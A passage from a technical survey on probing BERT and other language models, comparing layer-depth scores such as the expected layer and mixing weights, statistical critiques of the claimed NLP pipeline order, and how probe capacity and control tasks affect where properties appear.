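$$\left(L - \bar{E}_\Delta\right) \cdot \frac{\varepsilon}{S(L) - S(0) + \varepsilon}$$

This effect is largest for tasks with a low expected layer and a small total gain. It probably affects the entity task in the Dutch experiments, since the accuracy of those probes ranged only from 97.9% to 99.1%.

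The formula would work badly with single-layer probes for the same reason. In the semantic-graph test on BERT-base, the single-layer scores rise until layer 8 and then fall by about three points. From these scores, the formula gives an expected layer of 0.70. If the score instead stayed at its layer 8 value through the later layers, roughly as one would hope with a cumulative probe, the expected layer would be 3.10. Cumulative scoring lets the probe use information that later layers lose, and without it the average is hard to interpret.

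### The results for BERT-large

The table lists the tasks by expected layer, with the F1 scores that Tenney and colleagues reported for the first and last probes in each series. They trained new probes, so the scores differ from the earlier edge-probing results, by up to about five points at layer 0.

| Task | Layer 0 F1 | All layers F1 | Gain | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.5 | 96.7 | 8.2 | 3.39 |
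| Constituents | 73.6 | 87.0 | 13.4 | 3.79 |
| Entities | 90.6 | 96.1 | 5.5 | 4.64 |
| Dependencies | 85.6 | 95.5 | 9.9 | 5.69 |
| Semantic roles | 81.3 | 91.4 | 10.1 | 6.54 |
| Relations | 60.7 | 84.2 | 23.5 | 9.40 |
| Coreference | 80.5 | 91.9 | 11.4 | 9.47 |
| Semantic proto-roles | 77.7 | 83.7 | 6.0 | 9.93 |

The expected layers put the five tasks in exactly the pipeline order, which the mixing weights didn't quite do. The expected layers are also further apart, with about six layers between part of speech and coreference instead of four. The spacing is uneven, though, with constituents only 0.40 layers after part of speech and coreference 2.93 layers after semantic roles. Every task's expected layer is below 12.5, so on average the gains come in the lower half of the model.

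Named entities are harder to place in the order. The paper's abstract and the poster by Tenney and colleagues both list part-of-speech tagging, parsing, named entities, semantic roles and coreference, in that order. But dependencies are a form of parsing, and the expected layer for entities is about one layer lower than for dependencies. The centre of gravity for entities is also lower. The abstract's order is therefore right only if "parsing" means constituents. Another version of the abstract, on Google's research site, leaves out entities and lists constituents and dependencies separately, which fits the numbers better.

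The results don't firmly establish whether entities or dependencies come first. Entities have the smallest gain in the table, and raising their final F1 score by half a point would raise their expected layer by 1.6, to 6.25, well past that of dependencies. The same half point would raise the expected layer of relations by only 0.3.

Tenney and colleagues found that the tasks generally kept the same order in BERT-base, with the important layers at roughly the same relative depth. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) applied the formula to BERT-base for every task except part of speech. They confirmed the experimental findings but disputed the interpretation, because the order of tasks such as entities and dependencies can reverse depending on how many tokens the examples span.

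### Early gains and late weights

The two scores put the same tasks at very different depths. For many tasks, the largest gains come in layers 1 to 7 of BERT-large, whereas the mixing weights are concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues explain that a probe can guess many labels from shallow statistics, such as which words tend to occur together, so it gets most examples right using only the first few layers, while difficult examples may need much later ones. They also noticed that the largest weights usually fall on or just after the highest layers that still improve the probe's performance, especially when the weights are concentrated.

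A simple case shows how the scores can differ by so much without contradicting each other. Suppose that four fifths of the gain in a task comes from easy examples, which become readable at layer 2, and one fifth from hard ones, which become readable at layer 16. The expected layer is

$$0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 16 = 4.8$$

But if the later layers keep the information needed to label the easy examples, a probe with access to all layers does best by relying on layer 16 and above, where it can label both kinds. The expected layer shows where the typical gain comes from, while the weights tend to be largest at the layers with the most complete evidence.

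This explanation is plausible but probably doesn't account for the whole difference. If training hardly changes the mixing weights, the centre of gravity stays near 12, which may have happened with proto-roles and relations. The expected layer has no such starting point.

Those two tasks come right after part of speech when ranked by centre of gravity but are among the last three when ranked by expected layer. Over all eight tasks, the rank correlation between the two scores is only 0.24, so the order depends heavily on which score is used. Tenney and colleagues point out that the probes for relations and proto-roles keep improving up to the highest layers, which they take as a further sign that BERT has no localised set of features for these properties.

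If so, an expected layer of 9.40 for relations is not a reason to look for relations at layer 9. Gains spread over the whole model push the average towards 12.5, so a fairly high expected layer can result from gradual gains as well as late ones. A task with half of its gain at layer 1 and the other half at layer 18 would have an expected layer of 9.5, despite having no gain at layers 9 or 10. The problem is milder for entities. The model identifies many of them at layer 1, but a long tail of improvements follows, perhaps from fine distinctions such as whether a name refers to a place or an organisation.

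### Expected layers for parts of a sentence

*Derivational Probing* (2025) applied the expected layer to pieces of a single syntax tree instead of whole tasks, to see whether BERT builds the tree from the bottom up, from the top down or all at once.

The study used dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on, with the main verb at the root. In "The concert caused a major stir", the links from "caused" to "concert" and "stir" form what the study calls the macro-syntactic structure. The links within the subject phrase, "The concert", and within the object phrase, "a major stir", form two separate micro-syntactic structures. A bottom-up process would establish the links within the phrases before those around the verb.

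To recover the links, the study used a structural probe, a method that Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019. The probe learns a matrix $\mathbf{B}$ that transforms the token vectors so that the distance between two words approximates the number of links between them in the tree:

$$d_{\mathbf{B}}(\mathbf{m}_i, \mathbf{m}_j) = \lVert \mathbf{B}\mathbf{m}_i - \mathbf{B}\mathbf{m}_j \rVert_2$$

"The" and "concert" should be 1 apart, and "concert" and "stir" should be 2 apart, since the path between them runs through the verb. An algorithm joins all the words into the tree with the smallest total distance, and the score is the proportion of the correct links that this tree contains, ignoring their labels and direction. The two words' vectors, $\mathbf{m}_i$ and $\mathbf{m}_j$, are mixes of all the layers up to a given one, as in cumulative scoring, and a new matrix is used each time a layer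 is added. Because the score is a proportion of links, each gain corresponds to a definite number of them, so the expected layer is closer to a true expectation than it is with F1.

The study used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, 40,000 of them for training, and an automatic parser produced their syntax trees. The sentences covered four common patterns, such as a verb with a subject and an object. The study trained the probes five times with different random starting values. In both BERT-base and BERT-large, the overall score levelled off around the middle layers and didn't fall afterwards, as it had in earlier work with single layers. The study attributes the lack of a drop to the cumulative mix.

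In both models and all four patterns, the links around the main verb had the highest expected layer, while subject, object and prepositional phrases tended to come lower. This bottom-up order fits the general idea of the pipeline, in which local structure comes before global structure. But it is an order within one kind of syntax, so it can't show whether syntax as a whole comes before semantic roles. Distance may also explain part of the result. The words that depend on a verb are often further from it than an article is from its noun, and Slobodkin and colleagues found that the expected layer for dependencies rises when longer links are included.

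The same method gave a different result for GPT-2, which processes text from left to right. In its small and medium versions, the expected layers for the two kinds of structure were close together, so the structures seemed to develop in parallel.

The researchers also tested whether the timing matters for BERT's own predictions. They used 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". They scored each sentence by masking each token in turn and combining the probabilities that BERT gave to the original tokens. The correct sentence scored higher in 984 pairs with BERT-base and 983 with BERT-large.

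When BERT-base got a case wrong, the structure around the verb tended to form too early, before the subject phrase was complete, whereas in BERT-large's errors it tended to form late. In one example, subject and verb were joined only around layer 12, compared with about layer 5 in a successful case. The study concludes that there may be an optimal time for putting the sentence together. The 16 failures in one model and 17 in the other are weak evidence for this, particularly since they point in opposite directions. The comparison also shows only a correlation, because the researchers didn't change the timing inside BERT to see whether its errors changed too.

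## Do the original results support the order statistically?

Tenney et al. and Jawahar et al. inferred an order from their scores without testing it statistically. In 2022, Niu et al. ran tests on the published numbers and judged the claim that BERT mimics the pipeline "at best, inconclusive".

### Correlations over eight tasks

Niu and colleagues numbered the edge-probing tasks from 1 to 8: part of speech, constituents, dependencies, entities, semantic roles, coreference, proto-roles and relations. They calculated Pearson's correlation $r$ between this numbering and each depth score. The correlation is 1 if the scores rise in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear trend.

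For the centre of gravity (the average layer under the mixing weights), $r$ was 0.319 with a p-value of 0.44, meaning that unrelated scores would show a correlation at least this strong 44% of the time. For the expected layer (the average layer weighted by the gains), $r$ was 0.933 ($p = 0.0005$). The two scores therefore lead to opposite conclusions, even though they come from the same model and tasks.

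Much of the disagreement comes from the last two tasks, proto-roles and relations. The classical pipeline has no fixed place for them, and Tenney and colleagues didn't include them in the order they claimed. They are at positions 7 and 8 but have middling centres of gravity, which lowers the correlation. For the five tasks in the pipeline order, the correlation is 0.937 with the published centres and 0.965 with the expected layers, so the mixing weights support the order better than the correlation of 0.319 suggests.

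Still, five tasks are very few. A random order would be exactly right, as it is for the expected layers, once in 120 times, and would have at most one neighbouring pair reversed, as it does for the centres, five times in 120. With all eight tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.319 runs from about −0.50 to 0.84 by a standard approximation, so it rules out little. Five of the eight tasks also use the same corpus, so together they give less evidence than eight unrelated tasks would.

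### Gains that spread out instead of moving up

Niu and colleagues found that the pipeline order correlates almost as well with how unevenly the gains are spread over the layers. They measured unevenness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the gains from a uniform distribution. The correlation was negative ($r$ = −0.869, p = 0.005), meaning that tasks later in the order tend to have more evenly spread gains.

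They therefore proposed that, on another reading of the same data, BERT may have parallel "stripes" of surface, syntactic and semantic information running through all its layers, with the semantic information only spread more evenly. They call the expected layer a "layer torque" because a small gain in a high layer can shift the average as much as a large gain in a low one.

A simple case shows how stripes could produce the published results. Suppose that a share $q$ of a task's total gain comes at layer 1 and the rest is spread equally over all 24 layers of BERT-large. The expected layer is then

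$$\bar{E}_\Delta = q \cdot 1 + (1-q) \cdot 12.5 = 12.5 - 11.5\,q$$

With $q$ = 0.79, this gives 3.4, the published value for part of speech, and with $q$ = 0.26, it gives 9.5, the value for coreference. Other values of $q$ give the results for the other six tasks. In this example, no task's gains are concentrated above layer 1.

The real gains have roughly this shape. They peak within the first four layers for every task, and at layer 1 for six of the eight. A large gain at layer 1 is unsurprising, since this is the first layer with any context, but it means the order depends on the smaller gains at higher layers.

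The stripes weaken the evidence for the pipeline less than they first appear to. In the example, the part-of-speech probe makes half of its gain by layer 1, while the coreference probe takes eight layers. Context still helps with part of speech earlier, on average, than with coreference. *Derivational Probing* likewise interprets the expected layer as a broad description of how abilities develop with depth, not as a way to pinpoint layers.

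The two correlations are not enough to choose between the readings. Their approximate 95% intervals, ignoring the sign, are 0.67 to 0.99 for the expected layer and 0.42 to 0.98 for unevenness. The two measures are also bound to be related when most tasks gain most at layer 1, because spreading those gains out raises the average layer and lowers the divergence. Niu and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.879 between task difficulty and the dispersion of gains, so the order could instead run from easy tasks to hard ones.

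Other studies partly support the idea that information is spread across layers. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* found in 2020 that information was more spread out than performance peaks suggested. But that finding came from part-of-speech tagging, so the spread isn't limited to semantics. *SCALPEL* (2026), which disables individual abilities of language models by editing their parameters, located the most important layer for each of 67 linguistic tests. Tests of word forms peaked in the earliest layers, while semantic tests peaked throughout the model. This fits the stripes loosely, but finding that different tests peak in different layers doesn't show that a single property is spread over many layers.

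### Are layer numbers ranks or counts?

Niu and colleagues also call weighting gains by layer number a statistical fallacy, because they regard layer numbers as ordinal. Ordinal numbers give an order but not distances, like finishing places in a race.

This objection seems too strict. BERT's layers all have the same design, and the layer number counts how many of them a vector has passed through, so an average of layer numbers is meaningful. The objection is fair against anyone who treats the expected layer as an amount of processing, because layers can differ a lot in how much processing they do.

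It is also possible to work out when an uneven scale would change the order of two tasks. Let $C(\ell)$ be the share of a task's total gain made by layer $\ell$, and replace the layer numbers with any increasing values $f(\ell)$. The expected layer becomes

$$f(L) - \sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} \big[f(\ell+1) - f(\ell)\big]\, C(\ell)$$

The brackets are always positive, so if one task's share is higher than another's at every layer below the top, its average is lower on any scale. The choice of scale can change the order only when the curves cross. Suppose task X makes its whole gain at layer 6, and task Y makes half its gain at layer 1 and half at layer 10. Their expected layers are 6 and 5.5. If each of the first six layers counts as only half a step, they become 3 and 3.75, and the order reverses.

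In the stripes example the curves never cross, because a task with a larger $q$ stays ahead until the last layer. If BERT's gains look like stripes, the order of the expected layers doesn't depend on the scale, and the objection about ordinal data is much weaker.

As an alternative, Niu and colleagues ranked the 24 layers by their gains and compared this ranking with depth, using Kendall's tau. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that two rankings order alike minus the share they order oppositely, so it runs from −1 for complete reversal to 1 for complete agreement. Here, a high tau means the gains shrink steadily from the bottom of the model to the top, and a deep task should have a low tau.

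| Task | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.659 |
| Constituents | 0.413 |
| Dependencies | 0.493 |
| Entities | 0.377 |
| Semantic roles | 0.333 |
| Coreference | 0.428 |
| Semantic proto-roles | 0.370 |
| Relations | 0.261 |

These values correlate with the pipeline order at −0.793 (p = 0.02), slightly more weakly than unevenness does. Coreference also comes out shallower than constituents, which goes against the pipeline order. But ranking discards the size of the gains, so the many upper layers where scores barely change count as much as the few lower layers where they rise sharply. The gains were also available only as bars in unlabelled charts, which makes the small ones hard to rank.

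Pearson's correlation assumes evenly spaced numbers, so by their own standard Niu and colleagues should have used tau for the main test too. Using tau changes the result little. Over the eight tasks, tau between depth and pipeline order is 0.79 for the expected layer and 0.14 for the centre of gravity. By expected layer, three of the 28 pairs of tasks are in the wrong order, and only 111 of the 40,320 possible orders match the pipeline order at least as well.

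### Three groups of sentence tasks

Niu and colleagues took the ten sentence tasks that Jawahar and colleagues had tested on BERT-base and coded surface tasks as 1, syntactic tasks as 2 and semantic tasks as 3. Tau between these codes and the tasks' peak layers was 0.596. It fell to 0.269 when they left out the two surface tasks.

Both surface tasks peak at lower layers than all the others, so all 16 pairs of a surface and a non-surface task are in the predicted order. Of the 15 pairs of a syntactic and a semantic task, eight are in the predicted order, three are reversed and four are ties. Picking three of the eight syntactic and semantic tasks at random and calling them syntactic would give a match at least this good in 20 of the 56 possible choices, or 36% of the time.

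A second version of the test assigned each task to a different layer, choosing the combination with the highest total accuracy. This lowered tau to 0.455 for all ten tasks and 0.049 without the surface tasks. The requirement is artificial, since nobody claims that a layer can hold only one property, but it shows that some tasks are only loosely tied to the layer where their accuracy peaks. Tense, for example, moved from layer 9 to layer 5.

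The result depends even more on the task labels than on the method. After a reviewer questioned the labels, Niu and colleagues agreed that tense and the number of the subject and object are arguably grammatical. If these three tasks move to the syntactic group, tau for the syntactic and semantic tasks rises from 0.269 to 0.60, with no reversed pairs. This supports the pipeline order more strongly, but it leaves only two semantic tasks, and three of the 28 ways to pick two tasks at random would give an equally good result. Relabelling tasks after seeing the results is also a weak test. Surface tasks clearly come first in these data, but there are too few other tasks to establish whether semantics follows syntax.

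### GridLoc, a probe with weights for every sentence

Tenney and colleagues trained one set of mixing weights for each task, so the weights can't show whether different sentences rely on different layers. Niu and colleagues built a probe, GridLoc, that computes new weights for each sentence, over both tokens and layers.

At each layer $\ell$, a small recurrent network (one that reads the tokens in sequence) produces weights $\alpha_t^{(\ell)}$ over the tokens, and the probe uses them to average the token vectors into one vector for that layer:

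$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{(\ell)} = \sum_t \alpha_t^{(\ell)}\, \mathbf{h}_t^{(\ell)}$$

A learned vector $\mathbf{w}$ then scores each layer's average, and a softmax turns the scores into layer weights:

$$\beta_\ell = \frac{e^{\mathbf{w} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{(\ell)}}}{\sum_k e^{\mathbf{w} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{(k)}}}$$

The probe uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the layer averages, which it passes to a classifier. Niu and colleagues trained it on BERT-base for the same ten sentence tasks, using 20 random seeds (starting values for the probe) and 30 epochs (passes through the training data) per seed. They recorded the most heavily weighted layer at every epoch for each seed, which gave 600 values per task.

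The result was similar to the earlier one. Tau between these layers and the three groups was 0.503 for all tasks and 0.134 for the syntactic and semantic ones. Niu and colleagues consider this more robust because of the 600 values, but repeated training can only place each task more precisely, and there are still only ten tasks and one BERT model. Successive epochs of a run are also closely related, and the early ones may add noise, since in one run the weights didn't settle until about epoch 15.

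They also argue that attention weights don't overfit because attention isn't the training target. That can't be right as stated, because training adjusts $\mathbf{w}$ and the recurrent network to reduce the probe's error on the training examples, just as it adjusts mixing weights.

GridLoc solves one problem with mixing weights, the arbitrary split of weight between layers with identical averages. It scores all layers with the same $\mathbf{w}$, so two such layers always get equal weights. Vector length may be a bigger problem for GridLoc than for mixing weights, because doubling the length of a layer's vectors doubles its score $\mathbf{w} \cdot \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{(\ell)}$ as well as its contribution to the sum. As with mixing weights, this matters mainly for comparisons between models.

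### Layers vary between sentences, tokens mostly don't

The most heavily weighted layer varied between sentences, but the token that received the most attention was usually the same at every layer and made linguistic sense.

| What the probe predicts | Token with most attention | Standard deviation of top layer across sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Start marker | 1.47 |
| Which words occur | The word in question | 0.79 |
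| Depth of the syntax tree | Changes with the layer | 0.58 |
| Sequence of top-level constituents | First one or two words | 1.03 |
| Disturbed word order | The swapped words | 1.95 |
| Tense | Verb or its ending | 2.36 |
| Number of the subject | Subject noun or its ending | 1.19 |
| Number of the object | Object noun or its ending | 0.90 |
| A randomly replaced noun or verb | The replaced word | 1.59 |
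| Swapped clauses | Conjunction between the clauses | 0.95 |

A standard deviation of one or two layers is large when most syntactic and semantic tasks peak between layers 6 and 9. The order of the averages could still hold, because averages can be precise even when single sentences vary widely. Some of the variation may also come from recording only the layer with the largest weight. When several layers have nearly equal weights, a tiny change can move the largest weight from layer 6 to layer 11, while the centre of gravity would hardly shift.

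Tree depth was the exception in the token results. When GridLoc predicted how many levels a sentence's syntax tree has, its attention went to different kinds of words at different layers. Attention to prepositions peaked at layer 3.19 on average, verbs at 5.03, pronouns at 6.68, punctuation at 7.18 and nouns at 7.33. Niu and colleagues conclude that information from a single level of the pipeline, here different parts of speech, can occupy different layers. They also conclude that BERT must have linguistic knowledge, since the probe received no part-of-speech labels.

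The second conclusion goes too far. Prepositions are a small set of very common words, such as "of" and "to", and the vectors retain much of each word's identity. The probe may have learned that these particular words often introduce embedded phrases, without BERT representing prepositions as a class. The first conclusion has a similar weakness, because the layers where each kind of word helped this probe estimate tree depth may not be the layers where BERT works out the word's part of speech. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that the connection with tree depth is unclear.

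### A later attempt without probes

One of the critics has since found evidence that supports the order. Liu, Srinivasan and Penn (2026), in *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets*, looked for signs of early syntax and late semantics without training a probe. For each token, they checked whether vectors pointing in a similar direction were shorter or longer than the rest. They call the token a "repelling" magnet if those vectors are shorter and an "attracting" magnet if they are longer. Across 100 paragraphs and five models, including BERT and GPT-2, the repelling magnets in early layers were mostly function words such as "the". The correlation between magnet strength and word type reached about 0.8 and declined in higher layers.

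They then trained separate copies of BERT to tag parts of speech and to judge whether a text is positive or negative (its sentiment), and removed strong magnets by replacing their vectors with zeros. Removing repelling magnets at layer 1 cut tagging accuracy to 6.8% and sentiment accuracy to 61.1%, compared with 74.0% and 77.9% when they removed the same number of random tokens. Removing attracting magnets at layer 12 lowered sentiment accuracy to 69.6%, compared with 90.4% for random tokens, but left tagging accuracy at 90.2%.

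The early-layer result is striking, but the late-layer contrast is harder to interpret, because tagging accuracy at layers 10 and 11 was 94.9% whether Liu and colleagues removed magnets or random tokens. The tagging model may have had almost no strong attracting magnets to remove at those layers. The experiment also includes only one syntactic task and removes tokens for only one semantic task, so at best it supports a coarse division between early syntax and late semantics in BERT, not the five-step order.

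### Random seeds and error margins since then

The 20 seeds behind GridLoc varied only the probe, on a single trained BERT. A different seed for BERT's own training would produce a different encoder. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) trained BERT repeatedly with different seeds to measure such effects. On a test of gender bias in coreference, the averages for different BERTs had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with the 0.05 expected if BERT's training seed made no difference. The study also introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, a statistical test that accounts for variation between seeds and between test examples. *PolyPythias* (2025) extended this approach to models that process text from left to right, with ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found their training and internal representations largely stable. Neither study tested the pipeline order, but both provide the models needed to do so.

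Changing only the probe's seed can still change its accuracy a lot. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) trained its syntax probes with three seeds at the best layer of each model. Accuracy ranged from 47.9% to 62.5% for one version of Gemma 4, but was identical across seeds for one version of Llama 3.2. If another seed can move the score by 14 points, a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that a layer is the peak.

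Some studies now report error margins for the layers themselves. *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) used probes to divide models into groups of layers, then repeated the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of its data to get 95% intervals for the boundaries. The intervals had almost no width for Qwen1.5-14B but spanned 59 to 60 layers, about three quarters of the model, for Llama-3-70B. The study attributes the wide intervals to gradual transitions rather than a failure of the method. It could equally be that the probes can't locate a boundary in that model, and resampling the same data can't distinguish between these explanations.

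## Does a stronger or weaker probe move a property to a different layer?

Tenney and colleagues used the same two-layer network as the probe for all eight tasks, so their results can't show whether a different probe would have put the tasks at different depths.

A probe's capacity is how complex a function it can learn, which depends on its architecture, size, regularisation and training data. A probe with a lot of capacity may learn the linguistic task from the labelled examples, and its score is then weak evidence of what the model has computed. A probe with little capacity may miss information that the model's vectors encode nonlinearly. Suppose two numbers in a word's vector are each 1 or −1, and the word is plural when they are equal. A linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of the numbers with a threshold, can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, while a network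 with one hidden layer can classify all four.

Both problems can change a depth score. Here are invented cumulative scores for a model with four layers above layer 0.

| Probe | $S(0)$ | $S(1)$ | $S(2)$ | $S(3)$ | $S(4)$ | Expected layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 60 | 80 | 85 | 88 | 90 | 1.57 |
| Stronger, reads non-linear information | 60 | 87 | 89 | 90 | 90 | 1.13 |
| Stronger, learns the task from the words | 78 | 82 | 85 | 88 | 90 | 2.25 |

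In the second row, layer 1 already has most of the information in a non-linear form. The stronger probe can extract it there, but the linear probe can't until later layers rearrange it, so the expected layer falls with the stronger probe. In the third row, the stronger probe has learned which labels usually go with which words. This raises its score most at layer 0, which leaves less to gain at layer 1. The expected layer doesn't count the score at layer 0, so it rises.

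Higher scores at the bottom layers can only move the peak layer down or leave it where it is. A weak probe can also put the peak too low if the upper layers encode the information non-linearly.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each distinct word one of the 45 tags at random, roughly in proportion to the tags' real frequencies. If "dog" gets the tag for prepositions, it keeps that tag in every sentence. A probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag, and it can only guess the tags of words that aren't in the training data.

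They built a similar control task for dependencies, where the probe has to find the word that a given word depends on. They randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the linguistic task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

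The table shows results for part-of-speech probes on the first of ELMo's two layers. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a network with at least one hidden layer, and the ones in the table have one.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

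With ELMo's vectors of 1,024 numbers, the linear probe has about 46,000 weights and the larger MLP about 1.07 million. The extra weights raise accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer to 10 units recovers much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Hewitt and Liang also got more selective probes by training on fewer sentences or penalising large weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training and was then the most popular way to constrain it, didn't help consistently.

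The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The MLP often labelled words such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, although the annotators had tagged them as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP had enough capacity to combine two clues, that the word is part of a name and that it ends in -s.

On dependencies, though, the MLP scored 92.3%, while a bilinear probe (the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words) scored 89.0%. The MLP scored even higher on the control task (93.0%), so its selectivity was negative. Hewitt and Liang still think that a bilinear probe may be unable to extract some of the information about syntax in ELMo.

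### Which layer of ELMo is better at parts of speech?

Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer was slightly better than its second for part-of-speech tagging. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks and added an untrained baseline, which mixes context into ELMo's word vectors using random weights and so has learned nothing about how words combine. The scores on random tags below are the published accuracies minus the published selectivities.

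| Vectors | Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | MLP | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | MLP | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | MLP | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

Both probes are more accurate at layer 1 and more selective at layer 2. From layer 1 to layer 2, the linear probe's accuracy falls by 0.6 points on the real tags and 6.0 on the random ones, so its selectivity rises by 5.4. The MLP's accuracy falls by 0.3 points on the real tags and 4.6 on the random ones, so its selectivity rises by 4.3.

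Hewitt and Liang argue that a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech and is easier to pick up in layer 1, which is closer to the word vectors. Layer 1's small lead may therefore reflect better access to the words rather than better information about parts of speech. This is a good reason to distrust the lead, but it doesn't show that layer 2 is better, because selectivity rises whenever words become harder to recognise, even if the information about parts of speech hasn't improved. Since word identity tends to be harder to recover in later layers, selectivity will usually place a property in a later layer than accuracy does.

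Changing the probe had less effect than changing the score. Layer 1 stayed ahead, though its lead halved. The untrained network overtook layer 2 by only 0.1 points when the MLP replaced the linear probe.

The pattern for dependencies is less clear. In Hewitt and Liang's table, the bilinear probe is slightly more selective on layer 1 (6.7 against 6.2) and only the MLP is more selective on layer 2 (1.4 against −1.0), although they write that every probe was more selective on layer 2.

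Control tasks also assume that a high score on random labels can only come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its probe learns a prompt for the language model instead of training a separate classifier, and it scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. Judged by that gap, its selectivity, it would be the worst probe in the study, although another test had pointed to the opposite conclusion. Hewitt and Liang's results also support the objection. The same linear probe scores 75.7% on random tags with the untrained network and 65.2% with ELMo's second layer, so the control score partly measures how easily a probe can recognise words from the vectors.

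### Word identity and inflection in 25 models

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) trained a linear probe and an MLP on each layer of 25 models, from BERT-base to models with 8 billion parameters. The probes predicted a word's lexeme (its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection (its grammatical form, such as plural or past tense). The English data consisted of nouns, verbs and adjectives from an annotated corpus. When a model split a word into several tokens, Li and Subramani used the last token's vector.

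The linear probe was a ridge regression, whose weights come directly from a formula:

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

$X$ contains the training vectors and $Y$ their labels, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda = 0.01$ sets the penalty on large weights. The MLP had one hidden layer of 64 units. For the control tasks, each distinct word form got a random label. These are the results for BERT-base at five depths, with accuracy in percent and selectivity in percentage points.

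| Property | Score | Probe | Bottom | 25% | 50% | 75% | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word identity | Accuracy | Linear | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| Word identity | Accuracy | MLP | 90.6 | 88.8 | 80.8 | 71.9 | 62.9 |
| Word identity | Selectivity | Linear | 9.4 | 13.2 | 13.4 | 11.4 | 10.1 |
| Word identity | Selectivity | MLP | 2.5 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| Inflection | Accuracy | Linear | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
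| Inflection | Accuracy | MLP | 94.1 | 97.8 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 96.0 |
| Inflection | Selectivity | Linear | 34.8 | 48.6 | 55.6 | 59.6 | 60.9 |
| Inflection | Selectivity | MLP | 13.9 | 30.7 | 41.6 | 50.5 | 53.6 |

For word identity, the linear probe loses 35.1 points between the bottom and the top of BERT-base, and the MLP loses 27.7. Li and Subramani conclude that word identity becomes increasingly non-linear with depth. The choice of probe matters a lot here if the score uses a threshold. The linear probe falls below 80% somewhere in the first quarter of the model, while the MLP is still above 80% halfway up.

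The linear probe can recover inflection at each of the five depths, scoring between 89.7% and 98.2% in all 20 models with published English results. In BERT-base, the depth at which inflection scores highest depends on the metric but not on the probe. With either probe, accuracy peaks halfway up the model and selectivity peaks at the top.

Qwen2.5-1.5B is an exception. Its score for inflection peaks a quarter of the way up the layers with the linear probe and three quarters of the way up with the MLP. But with either probe, the scores at those two depths differ by less than a point, so the shift means little.

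The smaller drop in word identity with the MLP doesn't hold across all models either. In 13 of the 20 models, the MLP scores lower than the linear probe at the top layer. For Llama-3-8B, the MLP scores 56.8% and the linear probe 74.9%. For the smallest GPT-2, the scores are 7.5% and 53.0%. The linear probe's scores show that the vectors contain the information, so the MLP probably failed to learn the task.

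One likely reason is that an MLP with 64 hidden units isn't always the stronger probe. It compresses each vector to 64 numbers before choosing among many lexemes. With 768-number vectors and 1,000 possible lexemes, a linear probe has 768,000 weights and this MLP about 113,000. For inflection, which has only a few possible labels, the MLP is the larger probe. Comparing linear and non-linear probes can therefore mean different things for different tasks, which is a problem for any test of the pipeline order that uses just two probe designs.

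Li and Subramani read too much into the low selectivity for word identity, which they take as a sign that the probes rely mostly on surface correlations. A word's form nearly determines its lexeme, so the real task and the control task both amount to recognising the word, and their scores would be close in any case.

They also infer from the MLP's lower selectivity that its extra capacity captures spurious patterns. For inflection at the middle of BERT-base, replacing the linear probe with the MLP adds 0.6 points on the real task and 14.6 on the control task. But the linear probe was already within 2.3 points of a perfect score on the real task, so the MLP would look much less selective even if its whole improvement on that task were genuine.

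*Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) found that, averaged over 247 morphosyntactic tasks, linear probes and larger MLPs were about as accurate as the study's standard MLP with 50 hidden units. But each probe received a learned weighted average of all the layers, so changing the probe could have shifted weight from one layer to another without affecting accuracy.

### Rules for choosing a probe

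A common rule is to use a simple probe, usually a linear one, so that the depth score describes where a property is easy to read. A linear probe makes particular sense at the top of a model, where the final step is usually linear too. But the lower layers feed into attention and feed-forward steps, and training doesn't require them to arrange information for a linear classifier.

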